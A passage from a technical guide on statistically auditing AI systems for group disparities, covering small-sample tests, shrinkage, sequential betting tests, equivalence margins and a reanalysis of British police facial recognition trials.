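Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep the ordinary method for large groups and replace it for small ones. They mostly compare how often a system makes a favourable decision for a group and for everyone else, though the same method works for failure rates. The test has four steps:

1. Count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the group and outside it.
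2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate a Wald interval for the gap.
3. Otherwise, add one to each count and use a Bayesian model to draw many random sets of rates that are plausible given those counts. Calculate the gap for each set and keep the middle 95%.
4. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

Adding one to each count represents a flat prior, which assumes that every combination of rates was equally likely before any data were collected. For the group with 1 failure in 20, this model gives an interval of 1.2% to 23.8% for the failure rate, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

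The next table shows both kinds of interval for a model that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The gap is the difference between the rate at which the model predicts a high income for the group and the rate for everyone else.

| Group | People | Wald interval for the gap, in points | Bayesian interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 whose race is recorded as "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
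| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald interval is narrowest for the group of two, even though so little data should make it wide. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* found the same fault in Wald tests on the census data. In the worst tenth of comparisons for groups with fewer than ten relevant cases, the Wald statistic was about 40 times as large as a more stable statistic.

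Ferrara and colleagues trained models on the census data and on the COMPAS data about reoffending, using 20 random splits into training and test sets. They applied the size-adaptive test to groups defined by race, age, sex, and every combination of the three. For comparison, they applied a fixed rule that flags any gap larger than 10 points. The fixed rule flagged small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance. It missed a gap in a large census group because the gap was under 10 points, even though it was clearly not due to chance. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule gave opposite results in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test found no significant disparity in any split.

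This consistency is limited evidence for the new test, because a test with no power would also never find a difference. The experiments show that the two rules disagree and why, but they can't measure how often the new test is right, because the data are real and nobody knows which groups the models treat differently.

The choice of 30 as the cut-off hardly matters. Across all splits and groups in the census data, the test flagged 1,159 disparities with a cut-off of 1 and about 1,097 with any cut-off from 20 to 1,000.

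Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how extreme a small group's results must be for the test to flag them. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least 6 in a group of 10. If it rejects 50% overall, it must reject at least 9. If it rejects 90%, as hiring software might, the group needs at least 35 members and the system must reject all of them. A system that treated this group like any other would still do that 2.5% of the time.

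The flat prior can give misleading results when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of everyone else's cases and on none of a group's 20 cases. Adding one to each count puts the group's failure rate between 0.12% and 16%, so an auditor would conclude that the system fails more often for this group, even though it failed on none of the group's cases. A prior based on the average failure rate would avoid this. Ferrara and colleagues tried priors based on the training data, which narrowed the intervals for tiny groups considerably. But such a prior also pulls the group's estimate towards what the auditor already expected, so, like shrinkage, it can hide a group that the system serves badly.

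### Choosing which groups to borrow from

The simple form of shrinkage pulls every group's estimated failure rate towards the same average. But for Hispanic women over 80, results for other women, other Hispanic people and other people over 80 are probably a better guide than the average for everyone.

Herlihy and colleagues estimate each group's rate with a regression that adds together an overall level, separate effects for race, age and sex, and an extra term for that particular combination. The regression can also include other information, such as how often patients had been in hospital. A penalty pulls all these effects towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty the regression returns the raw rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose the size of the penalty by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and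 checking it on the rest.

They tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They had records of nearly 74,000 admissions, so they could calculate each group's rate from the full data and treat it as the truth. They then drew samples of 5,000, which is closer to what a real auditor might have. They divided each sample by race, age and sex into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. One sample included only six Hispanic women over 80.

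On average, the regression was substantially more accurate than the raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. But two simpler shrinkage methods, including the one in the worked example, did almost as well. The regression was usually the best of the three for small groups, and the simple method was slightly better for large ones. An auditor who only wants better estimates can therefore use the simple formula.

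The regression's main advantage is its tested confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A fourth method, which models the system's risk scores, produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

None of this made up for a lack of relevant cases. The researchers detected no variation between groups in the missed-case rate, which they attribute to the samples being too small rather than to the model working equally well for everyone.

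Regression can also test whether a combination of traits affects the failure rate beyond the separate effects of each trait. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the speech recognition data of Koenecke and colleagues, which has 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. They found evidence of such an effect for race and sex when they treated each recording as independent, but not when they averaged each speaker's results first.

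*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum of effects but chooses the amount of shrinkage differently. It estimates the error of the shrunken estimates from the data, using a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate, and picks the settings that minimise this estimated error. With two traits, it has only four settings to choose: one for the overall level, one for each trait and one for their combination.

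The method also extends to several organisations that use the same AI system. The clinic could improve its estimate for the second accent with results from other clinics, which would need to share only each group's failure rate and number of cases. In tests on speech recognition and on predictions from tabular data, the version for a single organisation always did about as well as strong existing methods, and it did significantly better in some tests with combined traits. Using other organisations' results improved accuracy in every test, even with only one other organisation. This version was the only method that consistently beat both the raw rates and a single average for all groups.

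If the borrowed figures come from the developer, the clinic's estimate moves towards the developer's own account of how well the system works. Relying on sums of separate effects can also hide differences between groups. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, race and sex affect approvals only in combination, so in small samples both methods would pull all four groups towards the same approval rate. Both methods include a term for each combination, but their estimates would reveal the problem only with enough data from the groups themselves.

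### Combining automated and human labels

An auditor may have many cases from a group but be unable to afford to have people judge them all. A language model can label thousands of them cheaply, but its mistakes, like those of graders working in different languages, can create a false gap between groups or hide a real one. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human labels to estimate the effect of those mistakes and correct the failure rate for it.

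*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

estimate = w × (average automated label on the calls without human labels) + average of (human label − w × automated label) on the calls with both

A label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much the estimate relies on the automated labels. For any fixed w, the estimate is right on average even if the automated labeller is biased, and the labeller's quality affects only the estimate's precision.

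Suppose two groups each have a true failure rate of 10%. For each group, the auditor has 2,000 calls with only automated labels and another 100 with both automated and human labels. The standard errors below follow from the formula and from the variance given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the labeller catches | 90% | 50% |
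| Good calls it wrongly flags | 2% | 10% |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error, combined with w = 1 | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Standard error, combined with the best w | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |

In the first group, adding the automated labels improves the estimate as much as more than doubling the number of human labels. In the second, giving the automated labels full weight produces a worse estimate than ignoring them, and even the best weight hardly helps. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that an automated judge is worth using when the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. In this example, the squared correlation is 0.72 for the first group and 0.12 for the second.

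A worse mistake is to correct both groups with human labels from only one. The automated labels alone give a failure rate of 10.8% in the first group and 14% in the second. If the auditor subtracts the first group's correction of 0.8 points from both, the rates become 10% and 13.2%. Adding more automated labels would not remove this false gap of about 3 points.

Each group therefore needs its own human labels, and the correction requires a minimum number of them. Arawjo's software does not correct a judge with fewer than 15 human labels, while *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends at least 50 per group before trusting the usual intervals. The method helps when a group has many unlabelled cases, but not for the dialect with 20 calls a year, because a person could check all of them in an afternoon.

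### Checking results as they arrive

If a group is too small to test this month, the auditor can keep adding new calls while the clinic runs its system, and may have enough after a year. But each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs an ordinary test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of declaring a gap when none exists.

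Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that allows the auditor to look after every case. It treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the two groups have equal failure rates. The auditor starts with imaginary wealth of 1. In each round they take one new case from each group, and their wealth is multiplied by:

1 + b × (second group's result − first group's result)

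A result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and b is the size of the bet, which the auditor must choose before seeing the round's results. With b = 0.5, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if only the second group's case fails, halved if only the first group's case fails, and unchanged if both fail or both succeed.

When the failure rates are equal, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round, indefinitely, and declare a gap once the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

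When there is a gap, the wealth tends to grow. At the clinic's failure rates of 4% and 24%, betting 0.5 each round brings the wealth to 20 after a little over 40 rounds on average. Smaller gaps need smaller bets. For rates of 4% and 7%, a bet of 0.29 takes about 690 rounds on average, while a bet of 0.5 takes about 2,000 because the losses cancel more of the gains. The auditor doesn't know the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use the earlier results to adjust the bet's size and direction after each round.

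Researchers compared a betting-based test with ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. Running an ordinary test on each new batch of data, without correction, produced far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level with each new batch mostly fixed this but detected real gaps more slowly than the betting method. The betting method also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through the audit.

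The auditor can also bet that the gap is larger than some tolerated amount. The closer the true gap is to that amount, the longer detection takes. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests against a tolerated gap, and aims to decide with as few queries to the system as possible.

The auditor can also change the sampling during the audit, for example by starting with random calls and later taking more from areas where many people have the second accent. The method of Chugg and colleagues allows this if each choice depends only on earlier results and the auditor knows every caller's chance of selection. The auditor then gives less weight to cases from oversampled areas. In their insurance experiment, uneven sampling by region slowed detection but still controlled false alarms.

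*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses similar weighting to decide where to collect human labels. It estimates how people from different demographic groups would judge the same material. A model predicts which groups the automated labels are least accurate for, and the researchers collect more human labels from those groups. The final estimate for each group is still unbiased.

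Waiting for more data is not always practical for very small groups. If a group makes ten calls a month, detecting a failure rate of 24% rather than 4% would take four or five months on average, but detecting a rate of 7% rather than 4% would take nearly six years. By then the clinic would probably have replaced the system.

### When outcomes can't settle the question

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) argues that auditors should describe a group like this as unresolved instead of reporting that they found no disparity. In the simulations mentioned earlier, its method needed about 30 relevant cases to detect a 15-point gap half the time. For groups too small to test, it recommends collecting more data, combining similar groups, or adopting policies that don't depend on a significant result. If there is reason to suspect harm, the auditor should examine which information the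 system uses to make decisions, how a trait could affect the outcome, and what the organisation's records show about its practices.

The number of cases needed to detect a gap in failure rates depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a clinic's booking system fails on three of five calls from a group that the auditor chose in advance, and on 4% of calls from everyone else. If the group's true failure rate were also 4%, three or more failures in five calls would happen about 0.06% of the time. Five calls are therefore enough to detect a gap this large, but too few to detect a problem that affects one call in ten.

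Evidence about the system itself can be conclusive without any statistics. If an engineer finds that the booking software rejects surnames with an apostrophe, every caller with such a name is affected, however few there are. Such clear evidence is harder to get from a speech recognition model, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters. An engineer may find that the training data contain no recordings of a dialect, which makes failures likely but doesn't show how often they happen. Outside auditors may not have access to the training data.

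Explanations of this kind can also be wrong, because it's easy to think of a reason a system would fail for almost any group. The auditor can use the explanation to make a prediction, then create cases to test it. They could enter 50 invented surnames, or ask a few speakers of the dialect to make 50 practice bookings each. A few speakers can't represent everyone who uses the dialect, but if the system fails on most of their bookings, the clinic has found a problem it might never have noticed from 20 real calls a year.

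The clinic can also let every caller reach a human receptionist on request, even before anyone has proved a gap. This would help people whose groups are too small to test.

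## Reading a gap, or the absence of one

For groups large enough to test, an audit produces an estimated gap and a confidence interval. The safest way to decide whether to repair the system, leave it alone or collect more data is to compare the whole interval with the smallest gap that matters.

### Comparing the interval with the margin

Suppose four clinics audit their booking systems, and each has agreed in advance to act on a gap of 3 percentage points.

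| Result | Calls per group | Failure rates | Gap in points, with 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 4% and 12% | 8.0 (5.6 to 10.4) | below 0.001 |
| Negligible | 2,000 | 4% and 4.3% | 0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) | 0.63 |
| Undecided | 200 | 4% and 6% | 2.0 (−2.3 to 6.3) | 0.36 |
| Significant but trivial | 20,000 | 4% and 4.6% | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | 0.003 |

Each clinic can read its result in three steps:

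1. If the whole interval lies beyond 3 points, the gap is large enough to act on.
2. If the whole interval lies between −3 and 3 points, the gap is negligible, whether or not the interval includes zero.
3. In every other case the audit hasn't settled the question, and the clinic needs more data or a fallback that it agreed on beforehand.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, call these outcomes fail, pass and insufficient information.

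An auditor who looked only at P values would report "no significant difference" for both the negligible and the undecided result. But the data rule out any gap that matters only for the negligible result. For the undecided one, the system could be losing 6 more bookings in every 100 for the second accent. The auditor would also report a significant difference for the trivial gap, although nobody at that clinic thought 0.6 points was worth fixing.

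Researchers often treat the failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) reviewed 147 biology articles from 2019. In 19 of them, the researchers combined males and females after finding no significant difference between the sexes. Some of the P values were as low as 0.15, and none of the 19 articles gave the size of that difference.

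A gap can also be statistically significant without being clearly large enough to matter. With 400 calls per group and failure rates of 4% and 8%, the interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be smaller or larger than the 3-point margin, so the clinic's result is still undecided.

Readers may disagree with the auditor's margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids this problem by giving the tightest margin its data support. For an audit, that margin is the size of the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors, which is 1.3 points for the negligible result and 5.6 for the undecided one. A reader who would tolerate only 1 point can see that neither result rules out a larger gap.

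The right response to an undecided result depends on the purpose of the audit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the main concern is to avoid false accusations, from screening, where the main concern is to avoid missing a problem. A regulator considering a fine should wait until the whole interval lies beyond the margin, while an engineer looking for problems can investigate any group whose interval extends even partly beyond it.

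All of this relies on a correct standard error. Huang and Hooker examined car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, using a regression to compare areas of similar risk. The usual formula treats whatever the regression can't explain as random noise. But pricing software gives the same driver the same price every time, so the unexplained part exists because the regression is too simple. Correcting for this changed some standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, and could make them larger or smaller. All 34 companies failed the test, with drivers in mostly minority areas paying $34 to $158 more a year. The data cover only one type of driver, and insurers dispute the measure of risk.

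### A company's audit of its own system

Anterior, whose software helps health insurers decide whether to approve treatments, used intervals in this way to audit its own system. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) set a margin of 5 points and counted an error whenever the software and a nurse disagreed about whether to approve a request or pass it on for further review.

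The interval for the difference between men and women ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points, well within the margin. Race appeared in the records for only 920 of the 7,166 cases, and the interval for the difference between white and non-white patients ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just inside the margin. But when the researchers adjusted for the medical guideline and one other trait, the interval for race became about a fifth to a quarter wider and crossed the margin. They call the result for race inconclusive, which seems right.

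The margin is generous. The software's error rate was about 6%, so a group could have an error rate of nearly 11% and still count as having no meaningful gap. The measure also combines wrong approvals with unnecessary reviews, which can delay treatment. A group with more unnecessary reviews and fewer wrong approvals than another could therefore have the same error rate.

### One significant result and one that isn't

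In the steroid trial described earlier, separate tests suggested a difference between two nearly identical effects. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, an article about teaching statistics, uses an invented example from Gelman and Stern in which the effects do look different. One drug helps mice stay on a rotating rod for 25 seconds longer, with a standard error of 10 (P = 0.012). Another adds 10 seconds, also with a standard error of 10 (P = 0.32). The difference is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, which gives a P value of 0.29.

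Auditors can make this mistake when they test each group against a fixed target. Suppose a system should fail on no more than 5% of cases. It fails on 70 of 1,000 cases from one group, which is significantly above the target (P = 0.004), and on 9 of 100 from another, which isn't (P = 0.07). An auditor might conclude that the system meets the target only for the second group, although that group's observed failure rate is higher. The gap between the groups is 2 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 7.8, so the audit doesn't show which group the system fails on more often.

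The mistake is common among scientists. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney found 53 articles claiming that a treatment or other factor affected males and females differently. Only 16 presented a significant interaction test. In 24, the researchers tested each sex separately and compared the conclusions.

### How far to believe a finding

A significant gap is more believable if there was good reason to expect it and the test had enough power to find it. Burke, Sussman and colleagues (2015), in *Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses*, combine the two with Bayes's rule, as doctors do when they interpret a diagnostic test:

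odds that the finding is real = (power / significance level) × odds before the test

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a gap for some group, and tests for it with 50% power and a 5% significance level. Among 100 such tests, 20 would involve a real gap, and 10 of those would be significant. Of the other 80, 4 would be significant by chance. So 10 of the 14 significant results would reflect a real gap, or 71%. In terms of odds, a significant result multiplies the odds of a gap by 10, from 1:4 to 2.5:1.

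If a subgroup difference has a 5% chance of being real before the test, and the test has 20% power, a significant result would be real only 17% of the time. Burke and colleagues suggest 5% as a generous estimate of that initial chance for the average published subgroup analysis in medicine. Of roughly 1,200 such analyses in major journals, 7% were positive, hardly more than the 5% that chance alone would produce.

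An auditor can often start from a higher probability that a gap exists. Speech recognition has worked worse for some accents in many earlier tests, so 60% might be reasonable for a new system. At 50% power, a significant result would raise that to 94%.

By the same reasoning, a non-significant result from an underpowered test is weak evidence that there is no gap. If the chance of a gap was 60% before the test, a non-significant result lowers it only to 56% when the test has 20% power, compared with 24% when it has 80% power.

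These calculations treat a gap as either present or absent, rely on a judgement for the starting probability, and assume a single comparison. Burke and colleagues consider a trial that makes ten uncorrected comparisons, each with a 20% starting probability and 50% power. If the trial reports one or more findings, they calculate only a 38% chance that all of them are true. They advise testing one or two subgroups and labelling everything else exploratory.

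Exploratory analysis can still find a real difference. In the BARI trial, researchers had little reason to expect that people with diabetes would do better with heart bypass surgery than with less invasive procedures. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did, and Burke and colleagues think most later evidence supports this finding.

### Adapting a checklist from clinical trials

In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) present ICEMAN, a checklist for judging claims that a treatment works differently in different patients. They collected 36 possible criteria from earlier publications, chose among them with a panel of experts, and tested drafts on 17 potential users. The version for single trials has five main questions, most of which are useful for AI audits.

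| ICEMAN question | In an audit of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Carries over. The plan should say which group the auditor expects to be worse off. |
| Did earlier evidence support it? | Carries over, but evidence about an old version may not apply to a new one. |
| Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation? | For one system, the auditor tests the gap itself. An interaction test is for comparing gaps between versions or settings. |
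| Did the researchers test few characteristics, or allow for the number? | The second half carries over. An auditor may have a duty to check many groups, so a long list isn't a fault. |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Carries over to traits such as age and skin tone. |

The P value counts no more than the other questions, so a very small one can't make a claim credible if it fails the rest. Users then rate the claim on a scale from very low credibility (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high credibility (more than 75%). Nobody has checked these percentages against outcomes, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

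The ICEMAN checklist covers only claims that a difference exists. Schandelmaier and colleagues say that claims of no difference would need other criteria, so a developer can't use ICEMAN to support a claim that its system has no gap.

The checklist may also be unsuitable for traits that researchers measure after treatment begins, because the treatment may have changed them. An audit has the same problem if it includes only callers who reached the end of the booking menu. If the system confuses people with the second accent and they hang up, excluding them removes the failures the audit was meant to find.

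The main thing missing from ICEMAN is a question about whether the groups had comparable cases. An audit needs this question because accents are not randomly assigned.

### Causes other than the system

A large, precise gap may come from differences between the groups' cases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested how often a model wrongly reported "no finding" on chest X-rays. The rate differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. With more than 25,000 cases in each group, chance can't explain the gap. But the two groups probably have different illnesses at different stages, so the gap could exist even if the model handled equally difficult cases equally well.

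Equipment and setting can have the same effect. In Bissoto and colleagues' study of enlarged hearts, one poorly served group combined patients who needed an interpreter with patients who had support devices, such as pacemakers or tubes. The model detected only 37% of the enlarged hearts in this group. A patient's language doesn't appear on an X-ray, so an audit by language alone might have shown a gap without identifying its cause.

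A sample can also distort a gap if some calls are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose the true failure rates at a clinic are 4% for calls with the local accent and 24% for calls with the second accent, but half of all failed calls end so quickly that the clinic never stores them. Of every 1,000 calls with the local accent, 980 remain, including 20 failures. Of every 1,000 with the second accent, 880 remain, including 120 failures. The recorded rates are 2.0% and 13.6%, so the recorded gap is 11.6 points instead of 20.

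Researchers disagreed about this kind of problem in a study of chest X-ray models. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) reported that models wrongly classified patients from under-served groups as healthy more often. It defined bias as a difference in performance between groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that biases in the datasets made the result hard to interpret. A second comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), made a related objection, and the original researchers replied to both.

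### Why equal performance can mislead

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), from Google and several other institutions, argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the data are plentiful and representative. If the groups differ in health or circumstances, the best possible model will usually have different failure rates for them.

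For example, suppose every patient has either a 10% or a 60% risk of an illness. A model estimates each patient's risk perfectly, and a hospital flags everyone with a risk above 50%.

| Per 100 patients | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 80 | 50 |
| Patients with a 60% risk | 20 | 50 |
| Ill patients | 20 | 35 |
| Ill patients the hospital misses | 8 (40%) | 5 (14%) |
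| Healthy patients it flags | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |

The missed-case rates differ by 26 points, even though the model's risk estimates are all correct and the hospital treats patients with the same risk alike. To equalise these rates, the hospital would have to flag everybody, flag nobody, or treat some patients differently from others with the same risk.

Equal failure rates can also hide a problem. If one group's cases are easier, a good system should fail less often for that group, so a 4% failure rate in both groups might mean that the system serves that group worse than it could.

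Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a controlled comparison to the usual breakdown by group. The auditor weights everyone in the population so that the overall mix of some characteristic matches one group's, then recalculates the failure rate. In the example, weighting all 200 patients to match the first group's 80:20 mix of risks gives a missed-case rate of 40%. This equals the first group's actual rate, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

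The choice of characteristic determines what the comparison tests:

- Matching on the information the model uses tests whether belonging to the group says anything more about the outcome, provided the model doesn't use group membership itself.
- Matching on the model's score tests whether the same score means the same risk in every group.
- Matching on the true outcome compares ill patients with ill patients and healthy with healthy. It can explain a gap if an illness looks the same in both groups.

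The researchers tried this on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the information used explained much of the variation in performance for a model predicting income, but generally not for one predicting who had public health insurance. Adding people's race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

A bad model can also pass a controlled comparison. A model that gave every patient a random score would pass the first test whenever the same information implied the same risk in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate errors due to poor modelling from errors that no model could avoid. They also warn that if the sample is unrepresentative, both the usual breakdown and their tests may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the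 sample.

Their argument applies best to predictions of uncertain events, where even a perfect model makes some errors. It is a weaker defence of a booking system, because if a human receptionist can understand nearly every caller, a large gap between accents is avoidable.

### Why the raw gap still matters

In the hospital example, ill patients in the first group are nearly three times as likely to go unnoticed. Explaining the gap doesn't by itself help them, but it does help the hospital choose a remedy. Retraining can't improve a model that already estimates risk perfectly, but the hospital could lower the risk level at which it flags patients or collect information that separates ill patients from healthy ones more clearly.

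Deciding what to adjust for is partly a moral choice. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* calls it a value judgement about which sources of difference are "allowable" and which are "nonallowable". Suppose callers with the second accent more often have old phones with poor microphones, and the gap disappears after adjusting for the phone. Anyone who thinks a clinic should serve people with old phones equally well will not accept that the adjustment excuses the gap.

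An adjusted gap can instead show where to intervene. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a study of Black and white patients after emergency surgery. Adjusting for the hospital and patients' characteristics greatly reduced the gap, which suggested that improving hospitals might reduce it in practice. Auditors should therefore publish the raw gap first, then any adjusted gap and the reason for each adjustment.

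### What an audit report should contain

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) asks auditors to document their choices, the reasons for them and the trade-offs. The next table adds further invented details to show what the clinic with the undecided result might publish.

| Item | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| System and sample | Version 2.1; random calls from May, including calls that ended early |
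| Failure | The wrong slot or none, among callers who asked for one |
| Cases and failures per group | Local accent: 8 failures in 200 calls. Second accent: 12 in 200. |
| Cases left out | 31 callers who didn't describe their accent, with 4 failures |
| Who judged the calls | One listener for each call; a second agreed on 48 of 50 |
| Raw gap and 95% interval | 2.0 points (−2.3 to 6.3) |
| Adjusted gap | 1.6 points (−2.7 to 5.9), adjusted for type of booking |
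| Smallest gap that matters | 3 points |
| Detectable gap | About 7 points, with 80% power |
| All comparisons made | Accent (P = 0.36), sex (P = 0.61), age (P = 0.08), uncorrected |
| Fixed in advance | Everything except the comparison by age, which the auditor added later |

If several cases come from the same person, the report should also give the number of people. With the counts, a reader can recalculate the interval, apply a different margin, and see that this audit was too small to rule out a gap larger than the 3-point margin. Even if both groups had failed on 4% of calls, the interval would have run from −3.8 to 3.8 points.

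## A worked case: British tests of police facial recognition

British police have published unusually detailed results from tests of their facial recognition systems, including how many people from each group the software wrongly identified. Readers can use these counts to recalculate the results and check whether the official conclusions follow.

In live facial recognition, cameras film people walking past and software compares their faces with photographs on a watchlist. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score is above a threshold that the police choose. A false match can lead officers to stop an innocent person. The software can also miss someone on the watchlist. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more people on the list.

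### The 2023 test

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested NEC's facial recognition software, which police use in London and South Wales (Mansfield 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, most of them recruited through agencies that supply film extras, walked past police cameras among ordinary crowds in London and Cardiff. They made about 4,000 walks over five days.

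The researchers later ran the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 police photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Police had never used a watchlist of more than 10,000. The longer list produced more false matches, which made it easier to compare groups. To measure false matches, the researchers left the volunteers' own photographs off the list, so any alert for a volunteer was wrong.

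At the default threshold of 0.60, the software found volunteers who were on the watchlist in 89% of walks and falsely matched volunteers who weren't on it in 0.3% of walks. Mansfield estimated that the false-match rate with a watchlist of 10,000 would be about 1 in 6,000, or about six false alerts on a day when 35,000 people walked past.

The report counted the software as equitable if there was no difference between groups, if the difference wasn't statistically significant, or if it was too small to matter in practice. The second condition is easier to meet when the test is small, and a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality. The report also said it made no correction for multiple tests, but under this rule a correction would have made it easier for the software to pass.

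### Seven false matches

The table shows how many volunteers the software falsely matched at least once.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of all walks | 26% | 29% | 45% |

Mansfield found no significant imbalance at 0.60 and concluded that the false-match rate was equitable by sex, ethnicity and age at that threshold or above. But only seven people were falsely matched, too few to reveal anything but a very large gap. Suppose an analyst compares the 170 White volunteers with the 209 Asian and Black volunteers, using an exact test that counts people instead of walks. The test can show a significantly higher rate for Asian and Black people only if none of the seven is White. To have an 80% chance of that result, their true rate would have to be about 25 times the White rate.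 If it were five times as high, the test would detect the difference only about 35% of the time.

None of the seven was White. If ethnicity made no difference, that would happen about 1.5% of the time, and the two-sided P value is about 0.02. Mansfield didn't publish this calculation, which uses the report's counts. The decision to combine Asian and Black volunteers came after those counts were known, so the P value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An exact test that keeps the three groups separate avoids this problem and gives a P value between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how it ranks the possible results.

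The imbalance by age is even clearer. All seven people were aged 21 to 30, a group that made about a quarter of the walks. If age made no difference, the chance of all seven falling into the same age group, out of the report's four, would be about 1 in 4,000. This comparison was also made after seeing the counts, but the evidence of a difference would still be strong after correcting for a handful of other traits.

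The seven false matches come from a run with relaxed settings for detecting faces. With the original settings, the software falsely matched six people. Again, none was White, and five were aged 21 to 30. The P values for these results are about 0.035 for the comparison of White volunteers with Asian and Black volunteers, and 0.02 for age.

The results at lower thresholds support the same conclusion. At 0.58, the software falsely matched 15 people, none of them White, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tests. Mansfield agreed that the ethnic imbalance was significant at the lowest thresholds. These results aren't independent confirmation, because someone whose score is above 0.60 will usually also be above 0.58. But they suggest that the imbalance seemed to disappear at 0.60 because there were fewer false matches to count, not because the software treated the groups equally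 at that threshold.

The report's advice to use a threshold of at least 0.60 is still reasonable, since it reduces false matches for every group. The third condition, that any difference is too small to matter, would have been a better basis for calling the software equitable at that setting. The laboratory would then have had to say how many extra false alerts for Black and Asian people were acceptable.

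Real deployments produce too few false alerts to show quickly whether a system makes more errors for some ethnic groups. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025) reports ten false alerts from 3.1 million images in the Metropolitan Police's annual figures. Eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority. If the system were equally likely to wrongly flag anyone, a result of eight or more would occur about 5% of the time if half the people walking past were from ethnic minorities, and about 1% of the time if 40% were. The ethnic mix of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged, because people are more likely to be mistaken for someone of their own ethnicity.

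### Missed identifications

The software found Black women on 83% of their walks and other volunteers on 90% (P = 0.051). Because the P value was just above 0.05, the report counted the identification rate as equitable by sex and ethnicity. The standard error calculated from the published figures is 3.5 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 14 points. The test could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

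The result is weak evidence for either a gap or equality. Black women had the lowest identification rate of six groups defined by ethnicity and sex, and correcting for six comparisons would raise the P value to about 0.3.

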